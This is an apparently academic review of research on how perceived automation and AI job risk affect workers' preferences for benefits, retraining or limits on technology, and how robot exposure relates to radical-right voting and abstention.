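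Workers with an algorithm for a boss were less satisfied and put in less effort. Several days later, however, they were just as willing as the other workers to let algorithms replace officials in decisions about parole, food stamps or police patrols. This was true even of those the algorithm had turned down for the better-paid task, one of whom complained, "An algorithm doesn't know me personally".

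The comments workers read as part of their task affected their views more than what happened to them did. They rated comments by experts, which were about AI for some workers and fashion for others. Those who read mainly positive comments about AI became slightly more supportive of using algorithms in government, and the change was still measurable days later.

The experiment didn't threaten anyone's job, and its policy questions were about government decisions, not employment, so it can't show how workers respond to the risk of being replaced. It does show that people can dislike what a machine does to them at work without seeing it as political. For example, a worker might resent her employer's new software and blame her manager without ever thinking to ask for a law.

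### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people learned | Perceived threat to own job | Policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh | How much risk others in their occupation saw | Unknown after the information | More redistribution after bad news |
| Ladreit | Machines were the reason for another firm's layoffs | No change | No change |
| Arntz and colleagues | Robots had not reduced total employment | Fell mainly among people who weren't pessimists | Optimists wanted less intervention, neutral people slightly more |
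| Gallego | ChatGPT could attempt their core task | Rose for some, fell for others | Threatened workers wanted more AI regulation, optimistic ones less |
| Haslberger and colleagues | ChatGPT could help with general office tasks | No change | Fewer limits on AI, more training |

The size of the surprise explains some of these differences. Golin and Rauh found a sizeable effect on redistribution only among people whose own estimates were far below the figure they saw. Most experiments don't produce surprises that large, and a worker who already puts her risk at 35% learns little from being shown a figure of 40%.

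Personal detail seems to help, but it isn't always enough. Gallego's videos about people's own occupations made some viewers feel that their jobs were at risk, whereas Ladreit's story about a food manufacturer didn't have that effect on readers. Zhang also told people about their own jobs but didn't detect a change in their policy views.

Disbelief can't explain every weak result. Of the people who rated Arntz and colleagues' texts, 87% found them trustworthy, but many still didn't change their policy views. Information also doesn't seem to need an expert source to have an effect. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, the effect of 100 points of bad news on support for redistribution was 0.31 standard deviations when the text attributed the figure to people in similar jobs, and 0.14 when it cited Oxford economists. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that workers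 trust economists more than they trust people in similar jobs.

People also have to understand what news about automation means for them. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, told some people how technology would affect routine, repetitive work and others how it would affect white-collar work. They expected both texts to raise support for regulation, especially among people who did the kind of work described. The average effect was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the information about AI. People who understand what AI can do may find it easier to see which parts of their jobs are at risk.

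In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment on science funding, by contrast, people who said they knew little about the issue changed their policy views most. The two results can both be right, because knowing how a technology works is different from having made up one's mind about a policy. A software engineer could know a great deal about AI and never have thought about how to regulate it. Either subgroup pattern could also be due to chance.

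The choice of policy question matters at least as much. Golin and Rauh asked mostly about taxes and benefits, and found that bad news raised support for them. In Gallego's study, workers changed their views mainly on policies aimed at AI, and hardly on traditional welfare. Haslberger and colleagues found that support for training rose while support for limits on AI fell. A study that measured support for "government action" with a question about only one policy could have reported a rise, a fall or no change, depending on the policy.

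Some of the disagreement may reflect changes in the technology and in the news about it. In 2019, Arntz and colleagues could use evidence about industrial robots to reassure people about automation. An office worker who has since seen a chatbot write reports might reasonably doubt that research on factories applies to her. Among Golin and Rauh's participants in 2022, those in food preparation saw the most risk of any occupational group, at 47%. They may have been thinking of ordering screens and kitchen robots rather than language models. The same question would probably bring other jobs to mind now.

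Haslberger and colleagues' result remains the hardest to reconcile with the idea that sociotropic worry has little effect. Most likely, different kinds of worry lead people to support different policies. People who feel safe but expect others to suffer have a reason to support training and benefits, but not to slow down a technology they find useful. People who feel threatened themselves have a reason to want limits on it. Gallego's results fit this explanation well, but Ladreit's fit it less well because readers worried about American jobs without wanting more help for displaced workers, though support for that help was already high.

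### Personalised estimates of risk

*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a project on the programme of an April 2026 conference, uses a survey experiment to correct people's beliefs about their own job's automation risk. It then measures how the correction affects their economic anxiety and support for public policies. The design is close to Golin and Rauh's, but the public has now had more than three years of experience with chatbots.

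Researchers can't correct a worker's belief about her chance of losing her job to AI, because nobody knows the true figure. They can't simply turn exposure scores into probabilities, partly because Yin and colleagues found 3.6-fold differences between language models' scores. If a researcher multiplied every score by the same number to produce a "risk", a worker who would see 15% with one model's ratings might see over 50% with another's. If she had guessed 30%, the choice of model would determine whether she was told her risk was lower or higher than she thought.

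Researchers could use this disagreement in an experiment by randomly showing each worker either a high or a low estimate from a real source and telling her that estimates vary. Because everyone would see an estimate, merely having read about AI couldn't explain any difference in views between the two groups.

An experiment like this could also help separate risk from timing if workers estimated their chance of losing their job to AI within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, both before and after seeing the information. A worker whose answers changed from 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% to 15%, 25%, 35% and 40% would expect automation sooner but think it no more likely within 20 years. If every answer rose by half, the perceived risk would have grown without shifting towards the early years. Workers in the experiments so far have answered questions about a single period or about technology's effects in general,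 so the results cannot distinguish these two changes.

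## Compensation, retraining or limits: which policies worried workers choose

Surveys can show what workers who worry about automation want from government, although something other than the worry may explain their preferences. Some researchers find that workers who feel at risk mainly want money in case they lose their jobs, while others find that they want employers to adopt technology more slowly.

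### The insurance argument

An unemployment benefit works like insurance that everyone pays for through taxes, so the people most likely to claim it gain the most from it. Suppose the average worker earns $50,000 and has a 2% chance of losing her job each year, and the benefit pays $20,000. The benefit would cost an average of $400 per worker each year, which a 0.8% tax on pay would cover. A worker on average pay would pay $400 a year and get back an average of $1,200 if her risk were 6%, but only $200 if it were 1%. Workers at higher risk should therefore want a more generous benefit.

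High pay can cancel out this advantage. A lawyer who earns $150,000 and also has a 6% risk would pay $1,200 and get back $1,200 on average. She might still like the security, and she would gain on average if the benefit rose with pay. The newer exposure indexes rank many well-paid occupations as highly exposed, so the insurance argument may be weaker for AI than for industrial robots.

Thewissen and Rueda (2019) found early support for the argument in European Social Survey data from 2002 to 2012. According to Gallego and colleagues, the study found that workers in more routine jobs were more likely to want the government to reduce inequality, even after controlling for many other characteristics. However, reducing inequality is a much broader aim than insuring people against automation, and someone could support it for unrelated reasons.

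*Dealing with Technological Change* (Busemeyer and Tober, 2023) reviews studies of specific policies, which have had mixed results. Dermont and Weisstanner (2020) found no relationship between automation risk and support for a universal basic income. Sacchi and co-authors (2020) found that workers at high risk were more likely to support minimum income schemes, but only under certain conditions. Im (2021) found that workers at risk were more supportive of active labour market policies, which include retraining. Kurer and Häusermann (2021) found that automation risk was associated with support for compensation, and less strongly with support for spending on skills.

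### Benefits or courses

People can support both higher benefits and more training if nobody makes them choose. Busemeyer and Tober therefore designed questions for an OECD survey in 24 countries that made respondents divide a limited budget between policies. They expected people who saw a high risk of losing their job to technology to put compensation first. They reasoned that workers facing a layoff could count on benefits to help with next month's rent, whereas a training course wouldn't help in time and might not lead to a job.

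The results matched this expectation. People who saw a high risk prioritized compensation over education and training, whether or not their country had generous unemployment benefits. Among people who saw little risk, those in countries with generous benefits were less likely to want more compensation. Busemeyer and Tober compare spending on skills to a luxury good, which people want once they have basic protection. On this view, workers who come to fear for their jobs put basic protection first again, even in a country with generous benefits, such as Denmark.

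A budget question measures people's priorities, not how much they want each policy. If a worker who used to split 100 points evenly between benefits and training now gives 60 to benefits and 40 to training, her priorities have shifted towards benefits. She may still want more of both than before, as Golin and Rauh's participants seemed to after very bad news about their occupation.

Questions that ask people to divide a budget are also poorly suited to measuring support for limits on automation. Unemployment benefits, a basic income, subsidies for struggling firms and training courses all cost the government money, but a rule against replacing staff with software costs it very little. A worker who most wanted to stop the layoffs could only indicate which kind of spending she would accept instead.

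### Slowing the technology down

Gallego and colleagues asked Spanish workers about slowing technology down in the 2018 survey that also measured how worry changes with age. They measured exposure to automation in two ways. They scored each occupation by how repetitive its work is (routine task intensity), and they asked respondents how often they did tasks that are difficult for machines. Respondents' answers about their own tasks predicted their concern better than their occupations' scores did, probably because people with the same job title can do quite different tasks.

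Most respondents thought new technology at work had good effects, and few wanted to slow it down. The worried minority were more likely to want it slowed, but there was little evidence that they wanted more compensation than other workers did. To test whether worry was the cause, Gallego and colleagues prompted randomly chosen respondents to think about technological change at work, then compared them with a control group and with respondents prompted to think about other problems at work. The experimental results were in the same direction as the correlations.

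Gallego and colleagues found that workers at higher objective risk of automation were no more likely than those at lower risk to want technology slowed or income redistributed.

But *Stop tech?*, which surveyed a panel of Spanish workers in 2018 and 2021, found that workers at higher risk did want to prevent or slow automation within firms. Again, they did not want more redistribution or compensation. The study's focus on policies closer to the workplace may explain the different result. These included giving trade unions a role in decisions about new technology, regulating the technology that employers use, and taxing technology firms. A union questioning an employer's new software is easier for a worker to picture than "slowing technological change", which can sound like opposing progress.

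The policies workers want may also depend on what worries them about technology. In *Unpacking Technological Risks*, Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego distinguish the risk of being replaced from "technostress" and from general apprehension about technology at work. A warehouse worker whose scanner times every movement might want strict rules on scanners even if she is sure of keeping her job. If a survey asked her only whether technology worried her, researchers could wrongly conclude that she fears automation.

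The Spanish results and Busemeyer and Tober's could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A worker might want first to keep her job, second to have an income if she loses it, and third to get training. She would choose benefits over training in a budget question and support limits on automation in a survey that offered them. To test this ranking properly, researchers would need to offer all three policies in one question and attach a realistic cost to each.

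It is still odd that worried Spaniards were no keener on compensation than other Spaniards. Gallego and colleagues suggest that politicians and the media had not connected automation with redistribution. A British experiment by Jeffrey, cited by Busemeyer and Tober, offers some support for this. Workers who felt vulnerable to automation didn't start out more supportive of redistribution, but arguments about fairness and inequality changed people's views. Most people may also have supported generous benefits already, so worry could add little.

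### American robots and foreign factories

Limits on automation resemble tariffs, which protect workers from foreign competition. Yet politicians talk far more about trade than about automation. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) report in *Why Populists Neglect Automation* that by April 2020 Donald Trump had mentioned automation, robots or technology in 29 tweets, and trade or tariffs in at least 528. They explain the gap by arguing that voters weigh two remedies against each other, and that the right balance depends on where the threat comes from.

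In their model, an economic shock such as automation gives society a total gain of A, but creates winners and losers. The winners gain αA, where α is greater than 1, and the losers' income changes by (1 − α)A, which is negative. The government can blunt the shock with a policy p, such as a limit on automation or a tariff. This makes A smaller, so the winners gain less and the losers lose less. Or the government can let the shock happen and take t from the winners to compensate the losers, who receive a smaller amount, ℓ(t), because some of the money is wasted along the way. If everyone starts with an income of I, the results are:

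winners' income = I + αA(p) − t

losers' income = I + (1 − α)A(p) + ℓ(t)

Chaudoin and Mangini illustrate this with I = 10, α = 1.25, A(p) = 10 − p² and ℓ(t) = ln(t + 1). If the government does nothing, the winners end up with 22.5 and the losers with 7.5. Limits on automation cost the winners 5 for every unit they save the losers (1.25 divided by 0.25). Transfers are much cheaper at first, but more is wasted as they get larger. Once the winners have paid 4, the losers have gained about 1.6, and each further unit the losers gain would also cost the winners 5. Limits alone would have cost the winners about 8 for the same gain.

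A voter who cares only about incomes should therefore start with compensation, and add limits only if she wants to give the losers more help than compensation provides. It makes no difference to her whether a robot or a foreign factory caused the losses.

An economic nationalist, who wants her country to import less and export more, prefers different policies depending on whether jobs move abroad or technology replaces workers. If jobs move abroad, a tariff protects workers and also reduces imports, so she wants a higher tariff than other voters do. Since the tariff already helps the workers, she sees less need for compensation. But if American technology replaces American workers, limiting it would hurt an industry that exports, so she would rather compensate the workers than limit the technology.

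Chaudoin and Mangini tested this in September and October 2020 with 3,154 Americans, who read an invented news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. The researchers randomly varied whether the company was replacing workers with technology developed by American firms, replacing them with technology developed by European and Asian firms, moving production to other states, or moving it abroad. Respondents then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the government should raise unemployment benefits, raise tariffs on cars, and limit companies' ability to replace workers with automation. The researchers calculated each policy's share of a respondent's total rating.

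| Cause of the layoffs | Unemployment benefits | Tariffs on cars | Limits on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American technology | 39.5% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| Foreign technology | 37.4% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Move to other states | 37.7% | 32.8% | 29.4% |
| Move abroad | 36.4% | 33.8% | 29.8% |

These are the estimates for October, and September's were nearly the same. As the model predicts, the share for benefits was largest when American technology was to blame, and the share for limits on automation was largest when the technology was foreign, but each policy's share differs by no more than about three percentage points between rows. Limits on automation came last in every row. Even when the cause was American technology, they ranked below tariffs on cars, which don't stop a company from buying robots. People's existing opinions seem to have mattered much more than the article did.

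A policy's share of the total rating can fall even if nobody likes it any less, so the change in shares may not be the direct evidence that Chaudoin and Mangini see of people substituting one remedy for another. Total ratings averaged about 180 out of 300 when American technology was the cause and 192 when jobs moved abroad. Multiplying these totals by the shares gives a rough estimate of the average rating for each policy. Benefits rated about 71 when technology was the cause and 70 when jobs moved abroad, while tariffs rose from about 58 to 65 and limits on automation from about 51 to 57. So people who read about offshoring mostly wanted more protection and about as much compensation.

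Only 63% of answers to a question about the main cause of the layoffs were correct, so the effects might have been larger if everyone had read carefully.

People may treat trade and automation differently for other reasons. Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, argues that people wrongly blame immigrants and foreign workers for losses that technology caused. That may well be true of politics in general, but it doesn't easily explain this experiment, because the article told people the cause. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, argue that offshoring angers people because an identifiable group of outsiders benefits. This would explain the experiment about as well as economic nationalism does. The article about foreign technology pictured the headquarters of Alibaba, a Chinese company, and readers may have disliked the idea of Alibaba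 winning even if they never thought about the trade balance.

Both explanations imply that people in countries that import AI should support limits on it more than people in countries that export it. An American translator might see a language model as a national success even though it threatens her job, while an Italian translator would be losing work to a foreign company. Chaudoin and Mangini also predict that if more automation technology came from abroad, American nationalists would start to support limits on automation in general, including American technology.

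### When layoffs bring no profit

People also seem to care about what society gets in return for lost jobs. In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) report on a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. They compared demand for strict regulation of workplace AI across scenarios with different effects on jobs and profits. Demand was highest when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

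This pattern fits Chaudoin and Mangini's reasoning. Limiting automation can prevent large gains, part of which could have gone to displaced workers. But if firms gain nothing from automating, there is nothing to share and little to lose from a ban. Fairness may also matter. Some of Ladreit's respondents accepted better work at lower cost as a justification for automating, but an employer that makes no money from sacking people doesn't have that justification.

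A purely self-interested worker would have little reason to care about her employer's profits, because losing her job would hurt her just as much whether or not they rose, unless she expected to receive some of the money. New jobs might help her, but only if she could do them. The results therefore suggest that many people judge workplace AI by its effects on the whole economy. This helps to explain why worrying about one's own job and wanting limits do not always go together.

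Political views affected people's preferences less than the scenario did. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenarios changed preferences across the political spectrum. Radical-right voters were as sensitive to AI's effects on jobs as other voters.

Sacchi and Buzzelli also asked about an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. A majority in every country supported one, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Such an authority could regulate employers, AI developers or both. The survey predates the autumn 2026 debate about frontier AI.

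### Can an income replace a job?

Compensation works only if people will accept money in place of their work. Jacobs tested this in his 2026 survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. He offered those with jobs a hypothetical guaranteed income if they quit, with benefits such as pensions and healthcare unchanged. The offer started at 60% of their current pay and rose ten percentage points at a time until they accepted or it reached 120%.

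Economists call the lowest acceptable offer a reservation income. In Jacobs's model it is:

reservation income = pay + (non-monetary value of working − non-monetary value of not working) ÷ value of an extra dollar

The non-monetary value of working includes a sense of purpose, the company of colleagues and social status. If a nurse earns $60,000 a year and would need an extra $12,000 to make up for what she would miss about nursing, her reservation income is $72,000, or 120% of her pay. If she would be happier at home, her reservation income is less than her pay.

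A slight majority of people would have quit for 80% of their pay or less, and about three-quarters for 100% or less, but 20% refused even 120%. That last share was 16% in Britain, 18% in both the United States and Denmark, and 29% in India, where the online sample overrepresented educated, urban office workers. It was similar for people with low, middle and high incomes, so attachment to work is not limited to well-paid professionals.

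Workers differed more in what they would do next. Jacobs grouped them by which aspect of work they valued most, relative to other workers. Among those who valued pay and benefits, 79% would spend their time on leisure or travel. Among those who valued purpose, learning or contributing to society, 57% would volunteer or care for others. Those who valued status were the quickest to accept an offer, but 55% would start a business, look for another job or continue some other kind of formal work. A guaranteed income might therefore be enough for workers who value pay and benefits, while those who value status might also want retraining.

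No plausible amount of compensation would be enough for the fifth of workers who refused every offer. Only limits on automation would let them keep their current jobs, which gives them a strong reason to support restriction, whatever they think about unemployment benefits.

These figures probably overstate how satisfied people would be with real compensation. Someone willing to retire on 80% of her pay may still be angry about receiving half her pay for a year. Choosing to leave a job is also different from being pushed out. On the other hand, the lowest option in the survey was 60%, so it doesn't show how many people would have quit for less.

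Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them asked for less compensation. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived threat was associated with a reservation income, the lowest they would accept, that was 2 to 4 percentage points lower. This estimate excludes people who refused every offer, and Jacobs warns that pessimistic people might both expect to be replaced and ask for less.

A sensible worker would find a guaranteed income more attractive when her job might not last. Take a worker 30 years from retirement who discounts the future at 5% a year, expects automation to halve her pay, and cares only about money. She should accept a guaranteed income of at least about 91% of her current pay if she expects automation in 20 years, and at least about 75% if she expects it in ten. An earlier expected date could make compensation more appealing even to someone who likes her job.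 Jacobs asked only about the chance of replacement within ten years, so his survey can't show whether the date has this effect.

### Before and after the job goes

A limit on automation has to be in force before an employer replaces its staff, because a later rule is unlikely to bring the jobs back. Workers who want to move straight into another occupation have to retrain before they are replaced. They can still retrain after a layoff, but without a wage while they study. Compensation can begin after workers lose their jobs, and a government can even raise benefits once layoffs have begun.

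The date a worker expects to be replaced should affect which policy she prefers. If she needs three years of evening classes to qualify for a new occupation and expects to be replaced in one year, the course will finish two years too late. She should want a limit on automation now, or generous benefits if she thinks a limit is unlikely to pass. If she expects to be replaced in ten years, she has time to retrain, and subsidised courses become more attractive. If she expects to be replaced in 25 years, she may not want to train for anything yet, since the new occupation might disappear before her current one.

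Busemeyer and Tober expect people to favour compensation when a risk is imminent, because benefits help immediately while education takes longer to help. But they tested this by comparing people who saw different levels of risk, rather than different timing. Someone who is certain to lose her job in 15 years is at high risk but has plenty of time to retrain, so a question about the level of risk could put her in the group that supposedly needs immediate help. Someone with a 20% chance of losing her job next month may need cash quickly, despite the lower risk.

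Chaudoin and Mangini's experiment may have favoured compensation because, in every version of their article, the company was already laying people off. A new limit on automation would probably have come too late for those workers. People might give limits a larger share if they read that the layoffs were planned for two years' time.

Menon and Zhang showed people forecasts with different dates for automation and asked about a basic income, retraining and limits, but the forecasts barely changed how soon people expected automation. They also asked about each policy separately, so respondents could support all three whichever date they had read.

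Newer experiments, including Haslberger's, vary other things. *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market*, an experiment registered to run from September 2025 to May 2026, describes AI as replacing workers, complementing them or requiring them to learn new skills. Participants then answer questions about unemployment benefits, job retention schemes, minimum incomes, publicly funded training and hiring subsidies. These policies would allow a good comparison between compensation and retraining, but none limits the technology, and the descriptions of AI don't differ in when it will arrive.

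No study has yet shown that workers' expected date of automation changes which kind of policy they prefer. To test this, researchers would need to change people's expected dates and then have them choose between a two-year delay, a training course and a benefit, each costing the same in taxes or higher prices. If timing matters as the theory suggests, people whose expected date moves from ten years away to two should give up the training course before the other options.

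## Automation and voting

Workers who want higher benefits or limits on automation need politicians to act, and voting is the most direct way to pressure politicians. Research on automation and voting mostly concerns industrial robots, which spread quickly through factories from the mid-1990s. Nearly all of it measures workers' exposure to automation by region or occupation, rather than when they expected a machine to replace them.

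### How researchers isolate the effect of robots

Places with many robots also tend to have fewer graduates and higher unemployment, and both can affect how people vote. Economists therefore estimate how many robots a place would have gained if each of its industries had automated at the national rate:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs) × (national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

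Suppose carmakers across the country add 10 robots per thousand workers and food manufacturers add 1. A town with 20% of its jobs in car plants and 10% in food plants has an exposure of 2.1 (0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 1). A town with 2% in car plants and 28% in food plants has an exposure of 0.48. Both towns have 30% of their jobs in manufacturing, so if one swings further to the right, the general decline of manufacturing can't easily explain the difference. Researchers also control for education, imports from China and other differences between places.

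Firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect votes. For example, they buy more in a boom, when voters tend to be content. Researchers often address this by predicting an industry's robot adoption from adoption in the same industry abroad, and using only the predicted part. They use foreign adoption because local politics in Turin, for example, is very unlikely to cause German carmakers to buy robots.

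This method can't separate the effect of robots from the effect of anything else that happened to the same industries everywhere at the same time. It also only compares places with each other, so if news about automation changed votes equally across the country, it would miss that change.

### Robots and the 2016 US election

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) applied this approach to 3,108 American counties. They compared the growth in robot exposure between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. Republicans gained more where exposure grew more, but the estimated size of the effect depended heavily on the method.

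| Method | Extra Republican vote share for each additional robot per thousand workers |
|---|---|
| No controls | 2.0 points |
| Controls for population, jobs, trade and offshoring | 1.2 points |
| Same controls, comparing counties within a state | 0.5 points |
| As above, predicting exposure from each area's industries in 1980 | 1.3 points |
| As above, also using robot adoption in Europe | 6.8 points (not significant) |

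The last estimate is very unreliable because European adoption barely predicted American exposure once Frey and colleagues included all the controls. They prefer the estimate of 1.3 points, which implies that a county at the 75th percentile of exposure would have swung about 0.9 points further towards Donald Trump than one at the 25th percentile.

The study's best-known result is that robots may have decided the election. Frey and colleagues calculate that if exposure to robots had grown 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the Electoral College by 278 votes to 260. But her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 percentage points. Since the true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimated 1.3 points, the odds that Pennsylvania would have flipped are roughly even. With the estimate of 0.5 points, she would have gained only Michigan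 and still lost the election.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They compared districts within the same country and election, so a national swing can't explain their results. Where exposure to automation was one standard deviation higher, radical-right parties won 1.8 percentage points more of the vote. That is a large effect for parties that averaged 5.7% of the vote, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.4 points.

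Anelli and colleagues also wanted to estimate the effect on individuals. This is harder because the people who lost most to robots may no longer work near them. A man who would have worked in a car plant in 1992 might now be a care assistant, an occupation that looks safe from automation. So they used labour market data from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs each of about 100,000 survey respondents would probably have had then, given their age, sex, education and region. They then combined how automatable those jobs were with how fast the respondent's country had adopted robots.

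Anelli and colleagues found that people whose exposure to automation was one standard deviation higher were 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right. The effect was 1.3 points when they replaced expert scores of how automatable jobs were with a 1997 survey in which workers said whether new technology would reduce the number of jobs.

The main weakness of this measure is that age, sex and education affect votes for many reasons besides robots. Controlling for social class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights reduced the estimated effect by about a quarter. A later version of the study, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), still found an effect after controlling for nativism, cultural traditionalism, globalisation and the feeling of losing status. According to Bocconi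 University, where all three researchers work, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th.

### Losing a job or fearing its loss

The robot studies combine people who had already suffered losses with people who feared them. In Anelli and colleagues' data, people more exposed to automation were less likely to have a permanent contract and thought they were more likely to become unemployed within the next 12 months. When Anelli and colleagues instead measured exposure by current occupation, which excluded people without a job, exposure still predicted radical-right votes. The effect therefore extends beyond people who are out of work, although some of those still employed may already have moved to a worse job.

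Im and co-authors (2019) studied how automation risk and economic insecurity together relate to voting in 11 Western European countries. As the risk in a person's occupation rose from 0 to 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale, the probability of voting for the radical right rose by 3.9 percentage points, and the probability of voting for a major right-wing party fell by 16 percentage points. Higher risk was associated with more radical-right voting among people who said they were "coping" on their income, but not among those who were finding it difficult. People in the worst financial trouble were the most likely not to vote.

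Im and co-authors conclude that fear of falling draws people to the radical right, while hardship keeps them from voting. They single out people who are just coping financially, but the link between automation risk and radical-right support was only slightly stronger for this group than for people living comfortably. This suggests that having something to lose is what matters. The survey also didn't ask about automation, so Im and co-authors had to assume that workers sense the risk in their occupation.

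Data that follow the same people over time are better suited to separating the effect of fearing social decline from that of losing a job. Im and co-authors cite research by Thomas Kurer, who used such data from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from the 1990s to 2014. He found that fear of social decline, rather than job loss, drove support for right-wing populists. Kurer and Palier (2019) conclude that a lower middle class without its old protection from economic change could transform elections.

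If fear of automation affects votes more than actual job loss does, workers' expectations about when automation will happen could influence their votes well before it does. But none of these studies measured those expectations.

### Threats to oneself and threats to everyone

Researchers who asked voters in 15 European countries directly about automation got a different result from the robot studies. People who felt personally threatened were more likely to support left-wing parties and less likely to support the populist right. People concerned about the collective risk leaned towards the populist right. The researchers suggest that a personal threat makes people think about money, while a collective one makes them think about status.

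These are correlations, and some of them depend on what the researchers controlled for. In countries with a populist-right party but no populist-left one, the link between personal threat and left-wing voting depended on whether they controlled for left-right ideology. The link between personal threat and populist-left voting disappeared when they didn't control for populist and nativist attitudes. It's unclear whether they should control for these attitudes, because automation might change them.

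The survey is unusually relevant to timing because it covered threats over 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers analysed each period separately, but this doesn't isolate the effect of an earlier date, since anyone who expects to be replaced within 5 years also expects it within 25. It would be better to compare people who expect to be replaced within 5 years with people who expect it 5 to 25 years from now.

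Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, found nearly the opposite for graduates. He analysed survey responses from 23,420 people in 27 OECD countries who were working or intended to work. The survey ran in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. About a third thought it likely that a robot, software or AI would replace them within five years. Graduates who thought so were about 3 percentage points more likely than other graduates to support populist or radical right-wing parties. They were also about 2 points less likely to support left-wing parties, but this difference was not statistically significant. Among people without degrees, thinking replacement likely made no clear difference.

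The result for the populist right has a p-value of 0.021. Knotz tested four groups of parties, and if replaceability made no difference to any of them, four independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 8% of the time. However, he had predicted a rise for the populist right, so this result was not singled out only because it was the most striking of the four.

The findings may conflict partly because some surveys ask about only one kind of threat. Suppose that feeling personally threatened lowers support for the populist right by 2 points and worrying about everyone's jobs raises it by 6. If 90% of personally threatened people also worry about everyone's jobs, compared with 50% of others, support for the populist right will be 0.4 points higher in the threatened group (0.4 × 6 − 2). A survey that asked only about people's own jobs would then suggest that personal threat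 raises support for the populist right, when it actually lowers it.

### Why threatened workers don't simply vote for compensation

Anelli and colleagues found that people exposed to robots moved away from both the pro-trade left and the liberal right, and towards right-wing parties that favour protectionism. Robots did not increase support for the left, even though its traditionally more generous benefits might be expected to attract workers who want protection from automation.

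Radical-right parties may offer some of the social policies that workers at risk want. Anelli and colleagues describe these parties' platforms as not very redistributive, but Knotz notes that the parties have recently become friendlier to the welfare state, particularly to benefits rather than training. This matches the priorities that Busemeyer and Tober found among workers who felt at risk. Yet Knotz found that views on social policy explained only a small part of why graduates who felt replaceable leaned to the right.

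Left-wing promises may also have lost credibility. Anelli and colleagues point out that governments had less money to spend after the financial crisis, and that the main parties of left and right had come to hold similar views on welfare. Unions used to connect blue-collar workers with left-wing parties, and Piero Stanig told PsyPost that their decline is probably part of the reason for the turn to the right. Robots may have contributed to that decline, since Western European regions more exposed to them saw larger falls in union membership as jobs moved to less unionised industries. These changes could explain why the left failed to gain from automation, but not why workers voted for the radical right instead of not voting at all.

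#### Loss of status

Benefits replace the income from a job but not the respect that comes with it, and some of the workers Jacobs surveyed would not have quit even if offered more than their current pay. Such people may prefer a party that promises to bring back factory work to one that promises benefits. Anelli and colleagues cite Gidron and Hall, who found that less educated men's sense of their relative status fell between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people who saw their status as lower were more likely to support the radical right.

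In the 2021 study, robot exposure still predicted votes after researchers controlled for loss of status. This is evidence against loss of status as the only cause, but it could still be one of several, especially since a few survey questions are a crude measure of something as private as status.

#### Blame for immigrants and trade

Wu argues that workers may vote for limits on immigration or imports because they blame foreigners for the effects of automation. *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* examines this using a survey of about 15,000 people in six European countries. It compares the risks people perceive from automation, globalisation and migration with their actual exposure, and attributes their misperceptions to concern about status rather than rational calculation.

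An experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, which Anelli and colleagues describe, suggests that automation can turn people against immigrants even when they know that a company is automating. Participants proposed which workers a company should lay off. They chose more immigrants when the company was adopting labour-saving technology than when it was simply restructuring.

There are good reasons to doubt that mistaken blame is the main explanation. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work, in which 35% gave technology as a reason and 32% gave jobs moving overseas. Many of these workers, then, did blame technology. Researchers also can't call a worker's view a misperception without knowing the real risk, which exposure scores may not measure reliably.

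People can also correctly blame technology and still want less immigration. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that 37.5% of respondents saw AI as replacing workers' skills and harming the economy. These respondents tended to favour taxing and regulating AI and restricting immigration. The study suggests that they may see immigrants as extra competitors for a shrinking number of jobs, which is reasonable if they expect AI to reduce employment.

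This combination makes it hard to infer support for regulation from votes. In 2016 Trump barely mentioned technology, and as Frey and colleagues note, few voters will have understood his promise to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs as one to restrict automation. Yet in a 2017 Pew survey that they cite, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, a view that no candidate had obviously represented in the election.

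### Staying at home

Some workers threatened by automation don't vote. Researchers who studied US presidential elections found that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered turnout by 0.64 percentage points, while competition from Chinese imports did not lower it. Individuals at risk of automation were 15% more likely to abstain. In a survey experiment by the same researchers, participants thought the government could do something about trade but expected it to be less effective against automation.

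Abstention could also explain some of the swing to Trump without anyone changing sides. Suppose a county has a turnout of 58% and splits its vote evenly. If turnout falls by 0.64 points, about 11 of every 1,000 voters stay at home. If all 11 were Democrats, the Republican share would rise from 50% to about 50.6%. That is a little under half of the 1.3 points that Frey and colleagues estimate for one additional robot per thousand workers, so at least some voters probably did switch. Abstention could account for all of their lower estimate of 0.5 points.

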